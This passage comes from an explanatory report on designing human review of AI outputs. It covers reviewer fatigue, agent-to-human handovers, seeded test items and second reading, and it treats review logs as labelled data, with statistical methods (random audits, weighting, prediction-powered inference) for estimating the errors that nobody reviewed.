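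Turan then simulated how fatigue affects a reviewer who handles these actions. In the model, the reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity, the number of reviews they complete before they start to tire. Each review after that lowers their chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches that minimum at the 65th review.

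| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's model of reviewer fatigue, with a capacity of 25, 57% of dangerous actions get through when the system sends every action to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it sends only the riskiest 64%. No person reviewed any actions, and the result follows from the fatigue curve he chose. By his own labels, two thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work.

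The result also depends on the order of the reviews. In the model, escalating more actions does harm because harmless ones tire the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives. If the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, extra low-risk actions would come last and could not reduce the number of dangerous ones caught. The supplier-payment company can sort its queue this way, but an agent that needs permission mid-task can't wait for its request to be sorted, so the warning applies more to permission prompts than to queues that can be sorted.

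The evidence on real people doesn't fit one curve. The mammography specialists showed no decline over 200 cases, while Anthropic's testers started at 17% detection, far below the perfect detection that Turan assumes for a fresh reviewer. A team would have to measure its own reviewers' curve before using the model to set an escalation rate.

### Late handovers

When a person takes over from an AI agent partway through a task, the timing may also affect how well they do. Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied this in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), using a field experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to two groups, and the data cover 680,676 chats. Workers in one group supervised an AI agent that handled some standard requests, and they handled all other chats themselves. The other group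 handled every chat without the agent.

For requests the agent could handle, chats became 16.8% shorter, but customer ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Customers were no more likely to contact Taobao again about the same problem. To see when human help worked, Wang and colleagues paired each agent-started chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled alone.

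| How the chat went | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm handed over a problem the AI couldn't solve | 4,879 | +19.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Algorithm handed over a frustrated customer | 954 | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker chose to take over | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| AI finished alone | 3,874 | −64.6% | no clear change | −0.86 |

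Handovers of frustrated customers came late in the chat and had the worst results. After these handovers, workers replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and did less to find out what was wrong or offer a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers thought these chats were too late to fix and made less effort. Workers who took over on their own initiative usually did so earlier, and their results were better.

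Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the two groups, but it did not randomize whether chats were handed over early or late. The customers who became frustrated may have had harder problems or shorter tempers, and matching on recorded characteristics can't fully correct for that. So the experiment is good evidence that supervision did not protect ratings overall, but weaker evidence that late handovers caused the poor results.

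Acting early still makes sense when the downside is small. A coding agent could ask for help after its second failed attempt, before it has built 20 more changes on a wrong assumption. This would lead to more escalations, some for problems the agent would have solved itself.

### Changing how people review

A short case file gives reviewers context they would otherwise lack. Jarmak recommends that it include what is at stake, a question the reviewer can answer in one line, the reason the system can't decide, and evidence that could prove the proposal wrong. In five experiments that Jarmak cites, explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong AI answers when the explanations made checking easier or when mistakes had more serious consequences.

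For a changed bank account, the file could show the original invoice beside the current record, recent payments and the supplier's telephone number. The number must come from the existing record, because a fraudster can print a false one on the invoice. For a code change, the file should include the request that the agent received. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, 14 of the 32 participants used the displayed prompt in their review. Some treated it as a requirement to check the code against, and others as an explanation of what the code did.

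If a case file cut the average review from ten minutes to eight, the company's reviewers could open 150 corrections a day instead of 120. They would catch 2.4 more errors in group B and prevent another $4,800 in losses. But someone would have to build the file and keep it accurate. If the model that proposed the correction also writes a summary for the file, it may repeat its misreading, so the reviewer needs easy access to the original document.

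To reduce deference to the model, reviewers can record their own judgment before seeing its answer. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with 199 participants, which Jarmak describes, measures of this kind reduced but did not eliminate reliance on wrong AI answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Participants gave the most effective versions the worst ratings, so a team that judges versions by satisfaction surveys would tend to drop the most effective ones.

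At the supplier-payment company, the reviewer could type the account number from the invoice before seeing the model's answer. If this added two minutes to every review, the team would complete only 100 reviews a day, and the detection rate would have to rise from 80% to 86% to make up for it. If the company did this only in group A, a rise to 83% in that group would be enough.

Smaller changes give the reviewer less to understand at once, but the evidence that they help is indirect. In Khojah and colleagues' study, the extra time participants spent on labelled code grew with the code's complexity. Seven participants in Oertel and colleagues' study said they ask the AI for smaller pieces so that they can follow them. Neither study tested whether people catch more errors in small changes. Splitting one change into six also means six approvals, and a reviewer who sees only one piece can miss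 a fault in how the pieces fit together, so the same person should review all six.

Breaks and rotation between tasks similarly reduce the number of reviews. A ten-minute break every hour would cut the company's reviews from 120 to 100 a day, so it too would need to raise the detection rate to 86%. The mammography results give little reason to expect such a large gain from rest alone.

Rotation may be more useful for preserving skill, since people who see only escalated items can forget what normal work looks like. In the Alibaba experiment, workers who supervised the agent also kept handling ordinary chats, and their ratings on those chats rose by 0.09 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to the time the agent freed up. They expect that full-time supervisors would notice trouble sooner but might lose skills and become exhausted from constantly handling angry customers.

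### Seeded items

A team can't tell whether any of these measures works unless it knows its reviewers' detection rate. It can estimate that rate by adding *seeded items*, whose answers it already knows, to the queue without telling reviewers which items they are. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. That interval is too wide to show whether a new case file raised the rate from 80% to 85%. An estimate accurate to within five percentage points requires about 250 seeded errors.

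Comparing individual reviewers is even harder. If 50 seeded errors are divided among four reviewers, each sees about 12. A reviewer who catches 10 of 12 has a catch rate of 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 98%. Any ranking of reviewers based on these results would mostly reflect luck.

Each seeded item takes the place of a real one. At the supplier-payment company, 50 seeded items displace 50 reviews in group B that would have prevented $8,000 in losses. Spreading the seeded items over 25 working days, at two a day, keeps the share of errors in the queue close to normal. Evans and colleagues did the same by distributing their mammograms over nine months.

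The accuracy of the estimate depends on which errors the company seeds. If it copies errors that reviewers have already caught, it will test reviewers on easy errors and overestimate their detection rate. Errors that reviewers missed and someone discovered later, for example when a supplier complained about a missing payment, make better seeds. If a reviewer approves a seeded correction, the system must remove it before the next payment run.

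Seeding a queue with known cases is more useful for measuring reviewers' attention than for improving it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether seeding helps people find rare targets and found no improvement in sensitivity over having two people screen each case. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* likewise notes that earlier research found people's tendency to miss rare targets hard to reduce.

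### Second reading

In Britain's breast-screening programme, two specialists examine each woman's mammograms separately. If they disagree, a third specialist or a group decides. Having two people review every item halves the number of items a team can cover, but the team can limit second reviews to the items where they help most.

At the supplier-payment company, 20 of the 40 corrections in group A are wrong, and reviewers catch 16 of them. The 24 corrections that they pass still contain four errors. If a second reviewer reads those 24, the expected number of errors caught per review slot is:

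(4 ÷ 24) × 0.8 = 0.13

Reading a correction in group B that nobody has read yet yields 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08 errors per slot. The company should therefore take 24 review slots from group B and use them to reread the passed items in group A. It would catch 3.2 errors instead of 1.9 and prevent another $2,560 in losses a day. A third reading would yield only 0.03 errors per slot, and a second reading in group B only 0.02, so neither is worth doing.

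This calculation assumes that the two reviewers err independently and that neither rejects a valid correction. Independence matters more, because if a convincing forgery fooled the first reviewer, it will probably fool the second too. Second reading is still the better use of the slots as long as the second reviewer catches at least 48% of the errors the first one missed. False alarms would change the comparison little, because reviewers would wrongly reject items about as often in either group.

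To keep the readings independent, the system should hide the first reviewer's decisions from the second. It should also mix the 24 items with unread ones. Otherwise, the second reviewer knows that a colleague has already approved everything in the pile and may defer to that colleague instead of to the machine.

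## Recording review decisions as labelled data

The supplier-payment company's reviewers make 120 decisions a day, or about 30,000 a year. A team could use each decision as a *label* (an answer attached to an item) to train or test software. But if the log stores only "approved" or "rejected", many of those labels will be misleading.

An approval can mean that the reviewer checked the item and found it correct, that the item has a tolerable flaw or one not worth arguing about, or that nobody read it. At the company, reviewers reject about 22 of the 28 wrong corrections they see each day, so about six of their 98 approvals are wrong. Treating every logged decision as correct would put the error rate among reviewed corrections at 19% instead of 23%.

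Rejections are ambiguous too. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied developers' replies to comments by CodeRabbit, an AI code reviewer, and found that developers rejected 17,500 of the 31,073 comments they had replied to.

| Reason for rejecting the comment | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The fault did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen the shortcut on purpose | 23.7% |
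| The developer preferred another style | 18.3% |
| The comment was outside the scope of the change | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with the problem | 4.7% |

In 42% of rejections, developers cited a deliberate shortcut or a style preference, and Lin and colleagues count these comments as valid but unwanted. A system that treated every rejected comment as mistaken would learn to stop raising real problems. The classification relies on what developers wrote, so some of the faults they denied may also have been real. About 300,000 other comments got no reply, so it is unclear what developers thought of them.

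Even an accepted comment may not have been worth making. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at one company accepted 73.8% of a review bot's comments, but the average time to close a pull request rose from under six hours to more than eight after they started using the bot.

### What to record

A useful record keeps the verdict separate from the reasons for it and from what happened later. This table shows a record for each of two invented items at the supplier-payment company.

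| Field | Code change | Payment record |
|---|---|---|
| Item as seen | Third version of a change to how the system retries failed payments, with the original request and test results | Image of the invoice, account number on record, proposed number |
| Model version | Coding agent 8, instructions 14 | Correction model 5 |
| Risk score | 12% | 10% |
| Reason for selection | Rule: all changes to payment code | Drawn by lot from group B |
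| Probability of selection | 100% | 50% |
| Reviewer | R2 | R4 |
| Time spent | 14 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Verdict | Accepted after a correction | Approved |
| Reason code | Wrong behaviour | Matches the invoice |
| Correction made | Maximum retries cut from 50 to 5 | None |
| Reviewer's confidence | 90% | 70% |
| Later outcome | No incident or revert after 90 days | Day 24: supplier reports a missing payment; the invoice was forged |

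The record needs a copy of the item, because a link may lead to a newer version that the reviewer never saw. Recording the probability that the item was selected for review makes it possible to adjust for items that nobody reviewed, as the next section explains. The reviewer's correction is often the most useful field for training, since it contains the right answer as well as showing that the model was wrong.

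When the forgery comes to light, the company should fill in the outcome and leave the verdict unchanged. If someone changed "approved" to "rejected", the record would no longer show that a reviewer had missed the error. Anthropic follows this principle in its vulnerability ledger. It stores separate severity ratings from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer, which let outsiders see how Claude's ratings differed from maintainers'. If a firm changes its rating after Anthropic has sealed the entry, the published entry shows both ratings.

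The list of reason codes should be short. Lin and colleagues' five reasons are a good start for rejections. Approvals need codes too, such as "checked and correct", "minor flaw accepted" and "not fully checked". Nitu leaves a case marked as incomplete when evidence is missing or contradictory, so that no one has to guess. Choosing a code takes perhaps five seconds, which means the supplier-payment company completes one fewer review a day, a loss of $145. A written explanation that took a minute would mean 11 fewer reviews a day, a loss of about $1,600, so the company should ask for one only when no code fits.

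Airbnb tested whether customer-service workers should label AI-suggested replies during a conversation or afterwards. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 40 workers labelled replies suggested during real conversations. They recorded which of two replies was better, whether they used it and why, whether the AI had consulted relevant documents, and what information was missing. Each worker labelled about 11 cases a day and remained about as productive as colleagues who labelled none. In a comparison of about 2,000 cases, most labels were as reliable when workers added them after the conversation as when they added them immediately. However, agreement on what information was missing was 76.5% when workers recorded it immediately and 63.9% when they did so later.

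### When a label is uncertain

Suppose two of three reviewers approve a correction and the third rejects it. The company can record the majority's answer, ask an expert to decide or keep the split. It should store every vote in any case, because it can work out the majority later.

Majority voting works well against lapses of attention. If three reviewers each catch 80% of errors and err independently, the majority catches about 90%. Voting doesn't help if two of the reviewers follow the wrong rule. Having three people review every correction would reduce the company's coverage from 120 corrections a day to 40, so it should use majority voting only on a sample.

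*Adjudication*, or asking an expert to decide, suits questions with a discoverable answer, such as who owns a bank account. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how people and language models label texts in several languages, an expert reviewed the labels with the most disagreement. Reviewing only these labels saves time, but the expert won't see mistakes that everyone makes unless the team adds some undisputed items.

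For matters of taste, such as whether code is readable enough, the team can keep the split in reviewers' votes as the label. A model can then learn to predict that two thirds of reviewers would approve, which is different from a 67% probability that the code is correct.

Labellers sometimes disagree so much that a field is unusable. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) studied Kleene, an AI code reviewer at the Japanese company GA technologies. A researcher and a language model each classified 80 of Kleene's review rules in five ways. Only one of the five classifications reached the minimum kappa of 0.40, so the main analysis left out the other four.

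Later events can also overturn a verdict, but an early lack of reported problems is weak evidence that an approval was right. If 40% of misdirected payments come to light within 30 days and 90% within 90 days, the company should wait 90 days before treating an approval as confirmed, which means its training data will be at least three months old. An engineer may also revert a sound change because plans have changed, so the later outcome needs a separate reason code.

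Labels can also lean towards the model's answer if reviewers see it first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 people on subjective labelling tasks. Those who saw a language model's suggestions were no faster but felt more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. Grading the model against these labels, instead of those from people working alone, raised its F1 score by up to 0.56 for some labels. F1 combines precision with the share of true cases found and runs from 0 to 1, so an error that large could make a poor model look excellent.

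*WhoSaidIt* avoids this by showing people the model's output only after they have made their own first judgment. They can then still use the output to catch things they missed. The supplier-payment company doesn't have to spend the two extra minutes on every correction, since five such reviews a day would produce 250 independent labels in ten weeks.

### Uses that need little data

The easiest use of the records is to switch off rules that waste reviewers' time. If 30 flags from one rule turn up no real errors, the rule's precision is probably below 10%. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance retires rules in its AI code reviewer. The company tracks each rule's precision and how often developers later change the code it flagged. If a rule is precise but developers rarely change the code, its advice is probably correct but unwanted. For example, one developer disliked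 a warning about writing the number 100 directly into a program.

Before ByteDance began removing weak rules in week 14, developers changed the flagged lines of Go code after about 20% of automated comments. By week 18 the share had reached 26.7%, compared with 35% to 46% for comments by people. There was no comparison group, and developers may have changed some lines for other reasons.

This method can remove rules that matter. ByteDance aimed for a change rate of about 25%. If it applied that target to whole categories of comments, it would keep comments about spelling errors (31.5%) and drop warnings about SQL injection, a way of attacking databases (11.5%). A rule that no comment mentions isn't necessarily useless either. Over 65 days, Kleene's comments never mentioned 205 of the 464 rules that were active during at least one review, but Asada and colleagues calculate that about 130 would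 have gone unmentioned even if the rule for each comment had been picked at random.

Recalibrating a risk score takes a few hundred outcomes for each range of scores. Suppose a new version of the company's model gives 200 corrections a 30% risk of error, and 24 of them prove wrong:

24 ÷ 200 = 12%

A score of 30% should therefore be about 12%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 17%, so the old score is too high, but the correct one is uncertain. At 12%, reviewing one of these corrections prevents $192 of loss instead of the $480 that the old score implied. That still ranks them above group B, at $160, but they would rank below it if the true rate were 8%. If reviewers noticed only 80% of the errors, the true number is closer to 30 than 24, and the score should be 15%. The company has to repeat the calculation for other scores and whenever the model changes.

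Adjusting the threshold often takes more data, because errors near it can be rare. The company would need about 700 random reviews in group C to be confident that the group's 2% error rate is above the break-even rate of 0.94%. The company also has to change the threshold and the scores together, because if the threshold stays at 20% when scores of 30% become 12%, all 200 corrections in the example will skip review.

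A team can also write past decisions into a model's instructions, sometimes from a single good example. Kleene does this with old review comments. It hides each comment from a language model and asks the model to review the same code. If the model doesn't raise the same point, Kleene drafts a rule from the comment. The company collected 3,579 comment threads and deployed 544 rules. Of the 464 active rules, 94 (20%) later led to at least one comment with a recorded code change. This may be an overcount, because Kleene can credit the same change to several comments.

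Asada and colleagues also tested the rules on ten code changes that each contained a problem. The model fully identified three problems without help, eight with the original comment and ten with the rule. The difference between eight and ten could be due to chance, so a team could start by pasting good comments into the model's instructions. However, the original comments leave out exceptions. In five cases where an exception applied, the model produced an unwanted change request four times with the comment and twice with the rule.

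Rewriting comments as rules can introduce ideas that no reviewer expressed. Asada and colleagues examined 56 rule passages that were cited as the reason for later comments. Two appeared outright in the original discussion, 38 added something to it, and the researchers found no source for the other 16. Some additions may be improvements, but a person should approve them. Nitu adds lessons to his instructions only after a review, and warns that instructions for last year's product can produce confident wrong answers.

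### Keeping a test set apart

A test set is a collection of items with trusted answers that a team uses to compare versions of a system. A few hundred items are enough to detect a large difference between versions but not a small one. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) used 200 AI review comments, half with a thumbs up from developers and half with a thumbs down. A model trained on such votes predicted 62% of them correctly, compared with 56% for an ordinary language model and 50% for guessing. The two models differ by only 12 comments, which could be chance. A thumbs down can also mean any of the reasons that Lin and colleagues found, so votes are probably hard to predict and weak evidence of quality.

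The team must not train on its test items, because a model can remember their answers without learning to judge new ones. Dividing the records at random isn't enough. If 20 invoices from one supplier are split between the training and test sets, the model may recognise the supplier, so all 20 belong in the same set. The test items should also be newer than the training items. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, tested their security system only on later alerts, because a random division would have let it learn from future attacks.

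A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of its instructions, all of which are really 80% accurate. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 85% on 200 items by luck. The team should confirm the winner on a test set it hasn't used before.

Using a language model instead of people to grade the results is risky. In Asada and colleagues' experiment, a model and a researcher agreed in 31 of 42 checks on whether a review had found the problem. The model was more lenient in ten of the 11 disagreements.

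### Training on past decisions

A triage model uses past decisions to predict which new items need human review. Turcotte and colleagues trained one for Sophos, a security company whose analysts investigate alerts from customers' networks. Its predictions are based mainly on how analysts recently handled similar alerts, such as those of the same type or about the same user account. Over six months of live use, it reduced the number of alerts shown to analysts by 61%, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%.

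The team had 474,034 alerts with analysts' decisions for its tests. The supplier-payment company would need almost 16 years to collect that many. But a much simpler method also worked reasonably well, and a smaller team could start with it. That method used only how often analysts had investigated each type of alert in the past 30 days.

A triage model learns the reviewers' habits, including the bad ones. Sophos labels an alert as benign as soon as an analyst decides not to investigate it. If analysts regularly overlook one kind of attack, the model will learn to close those alerts, and a test against the analysts' own decisions will count those closures as correct. The model could also reinforce its own mistakes, so Turcotte and colleagues excluded from the training data 728,834 alerts that the system had closed by itself.

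Lin and colleagues trained small language models to predict which of CodeRabbit's comments developers would reject, so that a filter could remove them. The best model reached an F1 score of 76%, compared with 64% for a large model without this training. If these scores refer to the rejected comments, and the usual 56% of comments in the test set were rejected, a filter that removed every comment would score 72%, so by this measure the best trained model would be only slightly better than having no AI reviewer.

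The most demanding use is to *fine-tune* the generator, or train it further on the team's own examples. ByteDance started with 120,000 review comments and refined them into about 18,000 training examples each for Go and front-end code, and 5,000 for each other language. Raw comments need this refining. *Code Review Automation* (2024) found that about 25% of the examples it inspected in such datasets were noise.

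ByteDance's staff then checked a sample of the system's comments every day and used the results to retrain it. Precision rose from 35.6% to a peak of 75% within 18 weeks. ByteDance also changed the rules during those weeks, so the retraining may not explain the whole rise. A more controlled comparison suggests that careful labelling matters. A model trained on examples organised by rule had a precision of 57.0%, while a model trained on the same number of randomly sampled comments had a precision of 16.8%. The test items came from the same set of rules, which favours the first model.

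Airbnb compared labels from live work with labels that people had produced separately in spreadsheets and a labelling tool.

| | Before training | Trained on separate labels | Trained on labels from live work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Match with people's choice of sources | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
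| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

About half the improvement came from training on either kind of label. The test items came from live work, which gives the last column an advantage. Live labelling also cut the time needed to update the models from three months to weeks.

Fine-tuning can improve one quality of a model's output while worsening another. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on the replies that workers preferred, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its score for matching people's choice of sources fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they trained only on preferred replies that workers had also used, the model scored 0.718 for helpfulness and 0.137 for matching sources. A team should therefore check accuracy separately from how much people like the output.

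### Privacy and staff ratings

Decision records can contain customers' bank details, unreleased code and a minute-by-minute account of someone's work, so removing names doesn't make them safe to share. Asada and colleagues could not release their data because confidential product information in the review comments had carried over into the rules. A model fine-tuned on these records may also reproduce parts of them. The supplier-payment company could keep invoice images in a restricted store with a deletion date, and use masked account numbers wherever the real ones aren't needed.

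Managers may want to use the same records to rate reviewers, and they have a legitimate reason to worry about someone who approves every item within seconds. But reviewers who know that the log affects their pay have an incentive to avoid marking items "not fully checked", to leave items open so that they appear thorough, and to agree with the usual majority view. This would make the labels less reliable for every other use. The ratings would also be unfair to reviewers who get the hardest cases.

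The company can reduce this risk by storing reviewers' codes, such as R2, apart from their names and telling staff in writing who may link codes to names and why. If it suspects careless work, it should test the reviewer with seeded items and talk to them, since a short review time may only mean the item was easy.

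## Estimating and correcting for what no one reviewed

Over 20 working days, the supplier-payment company's reviewers review 2,400 corrections, all from groups A and B. The other 37,600 corrections get no label, although they contain more than half of the errors. Labels that exist only for the items someone chose to review are called *selective labels*. A team that relies on them can't learn where its low risk scores are wrong.

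The problem is older than AI review. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in 2017, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). In 1983, medical statisticians had described a closely related problem, *verification bias*, in which estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong because only some patients get the definitive test. Lenders face the same selection problem, since they learn whether someone repays only if they make the loan (*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, 2020). *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further cases in financial auditing and content moderation.

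The company learns of some unreviewed errors in other ways, for example when a supplier complains about a missing payment. But complaints are also selective, because they cover only errors that someone outside the company notices and reports.

### How retraining makes the gap permanent

Two simple ways of estimating the company's error rate from its log give results far from the true figure of 60 errors a day. About 23% of the reviewed corrections are wrong, and applying that rate to all 2,000 corrections gives 467 errors a day. Counting every unreviewed correction as correct gives 22, the number reviewers catch.

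A risk score trained on the second kind of data would learn these rates:

| Group | True share wrong | Share labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% |
| B | 10% | 4% |
| C | 2% | 0% |
| D | 0.8% | 0% |

A review in group B would then appear to prevent $64 of loss instead of $160, and a review in group C would appear to prevent none. If fraudsters started forging invoices in a format that scores as low-risk, those corrections would skip review, and the next training set would record them as correct. Leaving unreviewed items out of the training data, as Sophos did with alerts its system had closed, avoids these false labels, but the model then has no examples from groups C and D, so its predictions for those groups are extrapolations.

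*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard statistical methods for adjusting an unrepresentative sample often fail with selective labels, even if the data include everything that influenced the selection. One reason appears in the company's log, where no correction in group C had any chance of review, so there are no labels from that group to adjust. The paper proposes filling some gaps with experts' decisions in cases where the experts are consistent. That would copy any mistake the experts share, and it can't help where no expert has decided anything.

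*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two conditions to generalize from labelled items to the rest. Items with the same recorded features must be equally likely to be wrong whether or not someone reviewed them, and every kind of item must have a real chance of being reviewed. The company meets both conditions in group B if it picks 80 of the 160 corrections at random. If reviewers instead pick the 80 that look suspicious, perhaps 15% of those are wrong and only 5% of the others, and the company can't detect the difference from its log.

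Differences between decision-makers can supply some of the missing labels. If two shift managers use different thresholds on similar corrections, one may review a correction that the other would have let through. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea but calls the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong. A random audit meets those assumptions because the company sets the chance of selection itself.

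### What a random audit costs and finds

Suppose the company reserves 12 of its 120 daily review slots for random audits of corrections that would otherwise skip review. The other 108 slots cover group A and 68 corrections from group B, which leaves 1,892 corrections to draw the audits from. The 12 reserved slots would have prevented $1,920 in losses if used for group B. The audits prevent about $340, so the company gives up about $1,600 a day.

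After 20 days, the auditors have reviewed 240 corrections. If they found four errors, the estimate is:

4 ÷ 240 × 1,892 = about 32 escaped errors a day

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 80. If the auditors also miss 20% of the errors in the work they audit, the estimate rises to 39 and the interval to about 11 to 100. The true number in the example is 33. After a month of audits, the company therefore still can't tell whether unreviewed errors cost $25,000 or $150,000 a day. It does know that the number of errors isn't close to zero, which it could not have learned from its ordinary reviews. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many audits.

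The estimate requires random selection. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes what the labels alone establish from what random sampling adds. Without random sampling, the unreviewed corrections could all be right or all be wrong, so the company's 2,400 labels would be compatible with any overall error rate from 1% to 95%.

A computer should draw the audited items, and nobody should swap a tedious one for an easier one. In *Governance by Evidence* (2025), which audited an AI system's labels on research papers, the human reviewer saw the source text but not the AI's labels or reasons. The company can similarly hide the risk score and mix audited corrections with ordinary ones, so that reviewers don't assume the audited ones are free of problems.

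False alarms distort an audit more than one might expect. Suppose the auditors catch 80% of errors but also call 1% of correct items wrong. If 1.75% of the items are really wrong, the auditors will report about 2.4%, an overestimate of more than a third. The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects for both kinds of mistake:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

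*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses this formula in a system where a language model labels sampled posts. The paper finds that for rare violations, the labeller's false alarms matter more than its misses. The system normally reports the uncorrected rate and applies the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. With human auditors, a simpler remedy is to have a second person recheck the four errors, which takes a few minutes each. This removes false alarms but does not catch the errors the auditors missed.

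An audit that finds no errors doesn't prove that there are none. The *rule of three* gives an approximate upper limit at 95% confidence:

highest plausible error rate = 3 ÷ number of items audited

If auditors find no errors in a month's 240 random audits, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1.25%. At that rate, 240 random draws would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. Up to 24 errors a day could therefore be going undetected, or 30 if auditors miss a fifth of the errors in the work they check.

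### Weighting the reviews

To estimate the error rate for all corrections, the company has to combine its audits with its ordinary reviews. *Inverse-probability weighting* does this by counting each reviewed item as 1 divided by its chance of selection. An item with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten, because it represents itself and nine similar items that were not selected.

The simplest way to apply this is to let each ordinary review count once, since it represents only itself, and to let the audits represent everything that the ordinary reviews passed over. Each of those corrections had a 12 in 1,892 chance of an audit, so an audited one counts as 158. If ordinary reviews found 429 errors in the 20 days and the audits found four, the weighted total is:

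429 + 4 × 158 = about 1,060 errors, or 53 a day

Allowing for the 20% of errors that reviewers miss raises the estimate to 66 a day, close to the true 60. Without weights, the same log gives an error rate of 18% (433 errors in 2,400 reviews).

Weighting relies on the selection probabilities in the decision record, and a few items can strongly affect the result. One more error in the audits would raise the estimate by about eight errors a day before the correction for misses. The same weights can be used in retraining, but four examples that each count 158 times could distort what the model learns. With so few audited errors, using the weighted data to recalibrate scores for broad groups is safer.

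A threshold that moves with the queue changes the selection probabilities during the day. This can be useful, because reviewers check some group C corrections in quiet hours, which provides labels that a fixed threshold would never produce. Those corrections can represent the busy-hour ones only if the two groups are similar, so a team shouldn't rely on them if, say, one large supplier sends all its invoices on Monday morning.

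### Aiming the audit

Most items reviewed in a simple random audit have no errors. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example in which a language model labels postings, 13% of postings have the feature of interest, and the model misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings then contains only about 18 misses, and the precision of the corrected result depends on those few records. The paper proposes sampling flagged and unflagged items separately within each group, and focusing the unflagged reviews where misses are most likely.

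This is a *stratified* audit. The team divides the items into groups, reviews a random sample from each and weights the results by group size. The risk score can define the groups even if it is badly calibrated. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* uses a model's stated confidence only to divide up the items, so the estimate remains valid if that confidence is wrong. A score that predicts errors well makes the interval narrower.

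If the company split its 240 audits across the unreviewed parts of B, C and D in the best proportions, the margin of error would shrink only from about 31 errors a day to about 29. But it doesn't need to audit group B if it chooses the 68 daily reviews there at random, because those reviews already show how often the other 92 are wrong. With about 134 audits in group C and 106 in group D, the margin falls from 31 to about 25, a reduction that would otherwise take about 50% more audits.

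Some questions aren't worth the audits needed to answer them. Group D's error rate of 0.8% is below the break-even rate of 0.94%, but confirming that would take about 16,000 audits, and a wrong decision about an average review in the group costs only about two dollars. The company should instead audit group D to look for a hidden cluster of errors, which a few hundred audits can find if the cluster is large.

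An audit can also correct published counts. *Governance by Evidence* audited 1,000 of 19,405 papers, chosen to match the mix of sources, then combined the error rates of several steps into one multiplier of 0.415 and applied it to its main automated count. A single multiplier is easy to use, but it assumes that the AI made mistakes at the same rate everywhere. If the AI's labels were more accurate for one industry than another, the corrected count would be too low for the first and too high for the second.

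### Combining a few human judgments with many model judgments

A language model can check every unreviewed correction for a small fraction of what a person costs, but nobody knows in advance how often it is wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the trade-off between using only human labels, which gives an imprecise estimate because there are few of them, and using only model judgments, which gives a biased one.

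*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, uses both. People label a random sample that the model has also judged, and their labels correct the model's average error:

estimate = share people call wrong in the sample + λ × (share the model calls wrong among all items − share it calls wrong in the sample)

In the original method, λ is 1. Suppose a model checks all 37,840 corrections from which the company drew its audits in 20 days and calls 3.5% of them wrong. On the 240 audited ones, its judgments compare with the auditors' like this:

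| | Model: wrong | Model: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor: wrong | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Auditor: fine | 4 | 232 | 236 |
| Total | 7 | 233 | 240 |

The model flagged 2.9% of the audited corrections as wrong, but 3.5% of all corrections. The audited sample therefore probably contained slightly fewer errors than a typical one, so the estimate should go up. With λ at 1, it rises from 32 to 43 errors a day. The margin of error also grows, from about 31 to 34, because the model's four false alarms add more noise than its three correct flags remove. When errors are rare, even a fairly accurate checker can widen the margin of error.

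A later version, PPI++, chooses λ from the data. Here the best value is about 0.42, which gives an estimate of 36 errors a day with a margin of about 25. If the model's judgments were useless, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would rest on the audits alone. (With only four errors, all these margins are rough.)

Matching the tuned estimate's precision without the model would take about 350 audits. At $132 in forgone savings per audit, the extra precision is worth about $14,000. If each model check costs five cents, checking everything costs about $1,900.

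The method has conditions that a busy team can easily break:

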